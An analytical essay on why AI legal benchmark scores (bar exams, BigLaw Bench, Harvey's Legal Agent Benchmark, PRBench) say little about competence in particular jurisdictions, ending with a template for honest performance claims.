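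For legal competence, the content of the exam matters more than the percentile. The Uniform Bar Exam is the same in every state that uses it and tests general principles, not a state's own law, so GPT-4's result can't show whether it knew Wyoming's law as well as New York's. Its score of 297 was above the pass mark in every participating state, which is the only sense in which it was enough to pass "in all jurisdictions", as Tech Brew describes it. Louisiana, the one civil-law state, sets its own exam. With a score of 265, the same answers would have passed in some states and failed in others. Pass marks had a similar effect in Taiwan, where some models passed the exam for lawyers but not the one for judges.

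### Legal scores in 2026

The broadest claims of 2026 don't specify a legal task or jurisdiction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says its model handles "the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". Harvey (2026), a company that sells AI tools to law firms, reported "broad gains in legal accuracy" for Claude Opus 5, which scored 11.7% on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark. GPT-5.5 scored 91.7% on BigLaw Bench, an older Harvey test, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey on GPT 5.5, Clio vs the Status Quo, Legal Innovators +* (2026).

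These two scores are so far apart partly because the benchmarks are marked differently. BigLaw Bench gives partial credit. In the Legal Agent Benchmark, a model produces a document from a folder of emails, contracts and other files, and it passes the task only if the document meets every criterion on an expert's list.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that, on 1,235 of the benchmark's tasks, the model met 90.81% of the criteria but completed only 19.09% of the tasks without a fault. These figures show that its failures were concentrated in some of the tasks. Every task had at least 23 criteria, so if the model had failed each criterion independently 9.19% of the time, it would have completed at most 0.9081²³, or 11%, of the tasks. Its chance of completing a task with the median of 56 criteria would have been 0.5%. The card does not show whether the tasks with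 more failures involve particular states or countries, because it mentions 24 practice areas but no jurisdictions.

Other evaluators got different results for the same model. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, measured 16.7% on 120 private tasks, and Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives 6.67%. Their software and marking differ, so a percentage from this benchmark means little unless the evaluator is named.

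Marking rules can also change the ranking. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* and Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* both use 120 private tasks, but Artificial Analysis also checks each document against the source files and gives no credit if it finds a material hallucination.

| Model | Tasks completed, Vals AI | Tasks completed, Artificial Analysis | Material hallucinations per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
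| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

GPT-6.2 Astra is fourth of these five in one ranking and first in the other. Its low hallucination rate probably helps. But Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest rate and still did slightly better under the stricter rule, so the choice of AI judges may matter too. With only 120 tasks, some of the differences could also be due to chance. Both evaluators break their results down by practice area but not by jurisdiction.

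The best score also depends heavily on the test. Claude Fable 5 led *LegalBench* in October 2026 with 88.56%. On micro1's *LegalReasonBench*, which uses long, realistic matters, the best model in the original evaluation scored 50.8%, and no model met every criterion on any matter.

### Tests that cover several countries

Harvey has begun to address the missing jurisdictions. Its *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2026) describes new tasks from the United Kingdom, Australia and Spain, written by more than two dozen experts. One task is to write a research memo on Spanish technology companies that agreed to cap salaries. Another is to determine whether a fund needs the Australian government's approval to buy part of a waste-to-energy project.

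Harvey says that leading models now meet around 90% of the criteria on the older BigLaw Bench, but that separate research found they can struggle more in more localised settings. It doesn't publish scores by country or details of that research, so outsiders can't check the size of the effect. Harvey also let local experts choose the tasks that mattered in their jurisdiction. This makes the tasks more realistic, but if Spain scored lower than Australia, it could mean that the Spanish lawyers chose harder tasks. In another post, Harvey reports customers in more than 60 countries, so even the extended benchmark covers only a small part of its market.

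*PRBench*, from the data company Scale AI, covers far more places. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 professionals write its 500 questions about law and 600 about finance, all in English, and encouraged them to hint at the jurisdiction where it mattered. An automatic classifier found 114 countries and dependencies in the questions, and 47 US states and territories.

These counts combine law and finance, so the number of countries covered by the legal questions alone may be smaller. Even if the 500 legal questions were spread evenly over 114 places, each would have only four or five. The best model scored 0.50 out of 1 on the legal questions, but Akyürek and colleagues give no scores by country. PRBench therefore shows how models do on a mixture of legal problems, but not whether a model is reliable in any one of the 114 places.

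### Is legal competence general or local?

People who treat legal competence as general can argue that lawyers don't work from memory. They identify the issue, find the rule and apply it to the facts, and these skills are much the same in Sydney and Los Angeles. On this view, a model that can't recall the deposit rule in New South Wales, but applies it correctly once it has the text, has legal ability, and testing it without the text understates that ability. The gap in recall is a problem for whoever builds the search tool.

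In Doyle and Tucker's state-law experiment, models could often apply rules that no state has adopted. Access to better legal sources also helps models. OpenAI's Astra for Law combines the GPT-6 Astra model with an index of US law and instructions for legal analysis. It answered 54% of 200 research questions correctly, compared with 38.7% for the same model with ordinary web search, according to *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* (Riley, 2026).

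People who treat competence as local reply that knowing which rule governs is itself a legal skill, and often the hardest one. A model that is confident in the 30-day rule most states follow has no reason to search for the 14-day exception that applies to this tenant. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells legal research tools, similarly notes that in real litigation the relevant law "is not packaged neatly inside the source materials". On this view, a test that supplies the right statute leaves out part of the lawyer's job, and a model has to show competence separately in each place.

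The search results also give this side some support. Astra for Law still failed 46% of the questions, even though every question was about the country its index covers. Toulme (2026), in *Introducing BigLaw Bench*, describes US case-law problems that leading models couldn't solve even with web search. Harvey selected them for that reason, so they don't show how common such problems are. In PRBench, web search raised o3's score on the hardest legal questions from 0.352 to 0.398 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.297 to 0.255. Akyürek and colleagues attribute such drops to over-reliance on outside sources. But these are old models, and the questions were meant to be answerable without search. Doyle and Tucker's results are harder for generalists to explain, because models did worst on minority rules even when given the rule.

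Under a strict version of the local view, no lawyer would count as generally competent, since none could demonstrate competence in every town whose ordinances might come up. The weakness of the generalist view is that it assumes the model has a complete library, while companies often publish scores for the model alone or with a library for one country. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) calls the product a "foundation for law firms", but Riley describes an index of US law only. A Spanish firm can't assume it would see the same improvement from 38.7% to 54%.

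The two views predict different results, so researchers can test them.

| Test | Result that favours the generalist view | Result that favours the local view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supply the governing text in a large and a small jurisdiction | Accuracy is equal | The small one still trails, mainly where its rule is unusual |
| Let the model search for the law itself | The gap nearly closes | The model often stops at a more common rule |
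| Include local exceptions that nothing in the question hints at | The model checks for them | The model finds them only when told to look |
| Rank the same models in several places | The order stays the same | The order changes from place to place |

Results will probably be mixed. A model might be equally accurate across jurisdictions when given the text of the law, but often miss exceptions that the question doesn't hint at. Its developer could then fairly claim that the model has a general ability to apply rules, but not that it can advise tenants in a state where nobody has tested it.

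### What the comparison with lawyers shows

Both sides appeal to human lawyers. A good Ohio lawyer who moves to Kentucky is still good at law, but can't practise there without permission. Separate state licensing supports the local view less than it seems to, because a licence is weak evidence of detailed local knowledge. Many states admit people largely on the Uniform Bar Exam, and candidates can transfer scores between participating states.

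The expectation that lawyers know the limits of their knowledge protects clients more than exam scores do. The American Bar Association's model rules let a lawyer take on an unfamiliar field after the necessary study, or by working with someone who already knows it. A lawyer who guesses instead is not competent, even with a high exam score.

We can also infer less from a model's exam result than from a person's. Someone who passes the bar exam has usually spent years in law school and can be expected to look up a case before citing it. GPT-4 passed the exam but gave wrong answers to 58% of Dahl and colleagues' questions about real federal cases. Few lawyers could have answered those questions from memory either, but a lawyer would normally have checked or admitted not knowing.

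Comparing a model with lawyers therefore requires testing whether it declines, searches or asks for help more often where it knows less. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right in California and 60 of 100 in Wyoming. If it answers the rest wrongly, users in Wyoming get four times as many wrong answers as users in California. If it instead declines 30 of the 40 Wyoming questions it would have got wrong, users in both states get ten wrong answers, and the model behaves much more like a careful lawyer from out of state.

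In Legal Support Network's *Harvey*, the company describes GPT-5.2 as much better at knowing what it can and can't do, and cites a BigLaw Bench score of 89.8%. But an overall score doesn't show whether a model is more cautious where it is less accurate. Newer models aren't always more cautious. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right and more wrong answers. Those questions weren't specifically about law, and nobody seems to have published how often models decline questions about each jurisdiction's law.

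Lawyers did better than AI products in some parts of Vals AI's 2025 research test. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) quotes Vals AI's conclusion about "the enduring edge of human judgment in complex, multi-jurisdictional reasoning". That conclusion is based on the test's 14 multi-jurisdiction questions.

### Finance, public services and medicine

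The same problem arises, to varying degrees, in any field where the right answer depends on the place. Akyürek and colleagues had their finance experts indicate jurisdictions too, and found that models with similar overall scores can differ widely on particular skills. On a group of criteria about international corporate tax, the best model scored 0.76 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.34. A single score for "finance" would hide that difference from someone who needs tax advice. Wang and Suresh found that chatbots assume a country when people ask about public services, so a general score for those questions has the same weakness. The Korean exam comparison suggested that medicine depends less on place.

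### A form for an honest claim

A claim about legal ability should include the model and version, the task, the jurisdiction and level of court, the date of the law, the tools allowed, the number of questions, and the error rate with its margin of error. It should give the average accuracy and the accuracy for the worst group, which can be far lower. The three scores for Fable 5.1 show that the claim should also include the marking rule.

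A claim about a test score should name every model that contributed answers, because a score reported for one model can include answers from others. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, Vals AI let older Claude models complete tasks when safety filters blocked Fable 5.1. Counting those tasks as failures lowers Fable 5.1's score from 6.67% to 5.83%.

Claims about AI performance on bar exams are still fairly common. In March 2026, the legal research company Descrybe announced that its new "legal reasoning tool", DescrybeLM, outperformed ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on a bar exam benchmark. According to LawNext's *AI Legal Research Startup Descrybe Launches Legal Reasoning Tool* (2026), DescrybeLM answered all 200 questions from a practice exam correctly, while ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 88.5% and 93.5%.

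DescrybeLM's lead on these questions is unlikely to be luck. It missed none, while the best general model missed 13. If the two were equally accurate, all 13 differences would favour the same system only about once in 4,000 tries. But practice questions circulate widely, so any of these systems may have seen some of them before. A reader could also easily take the announcement to mean that DescrybeLM is better at law in general. Here is the claim in the form above.

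| Item | Claim for DescrybeLM |
| --- | --- |
| Model and version | DescrybeLM, as launched in March 2026 |
| Task | Multiple-choice questions from a practice bar exam |
| Jurisdiction and level of court | General US principles; no state's own law and no particular level of court |
| Date of the law | The date of the exam's answer key, for Descrybe to supply |
| Tools allowed | Whether it could search a legal database during the exam, for Descrybe to supply |
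| Marking rule | Share of questions with the right option chosen |
| Number of questions | 200 |
| Error rate and margin | 0%; the true rate on similar questions could be up to about 1.5% |
| Worst result | 0% errors in every subject; the true rate in any one subject could be up to about 10% |

The last row assumes that the questions are divided evenly among the exam's seven subjects, about 28 in each. A press release could summarize the table in two sentences: "DescrybeLM answered all 200 multiple-choice questions on a practice exam about general US law. We have not shown how accurate it is on the law of any particular state."
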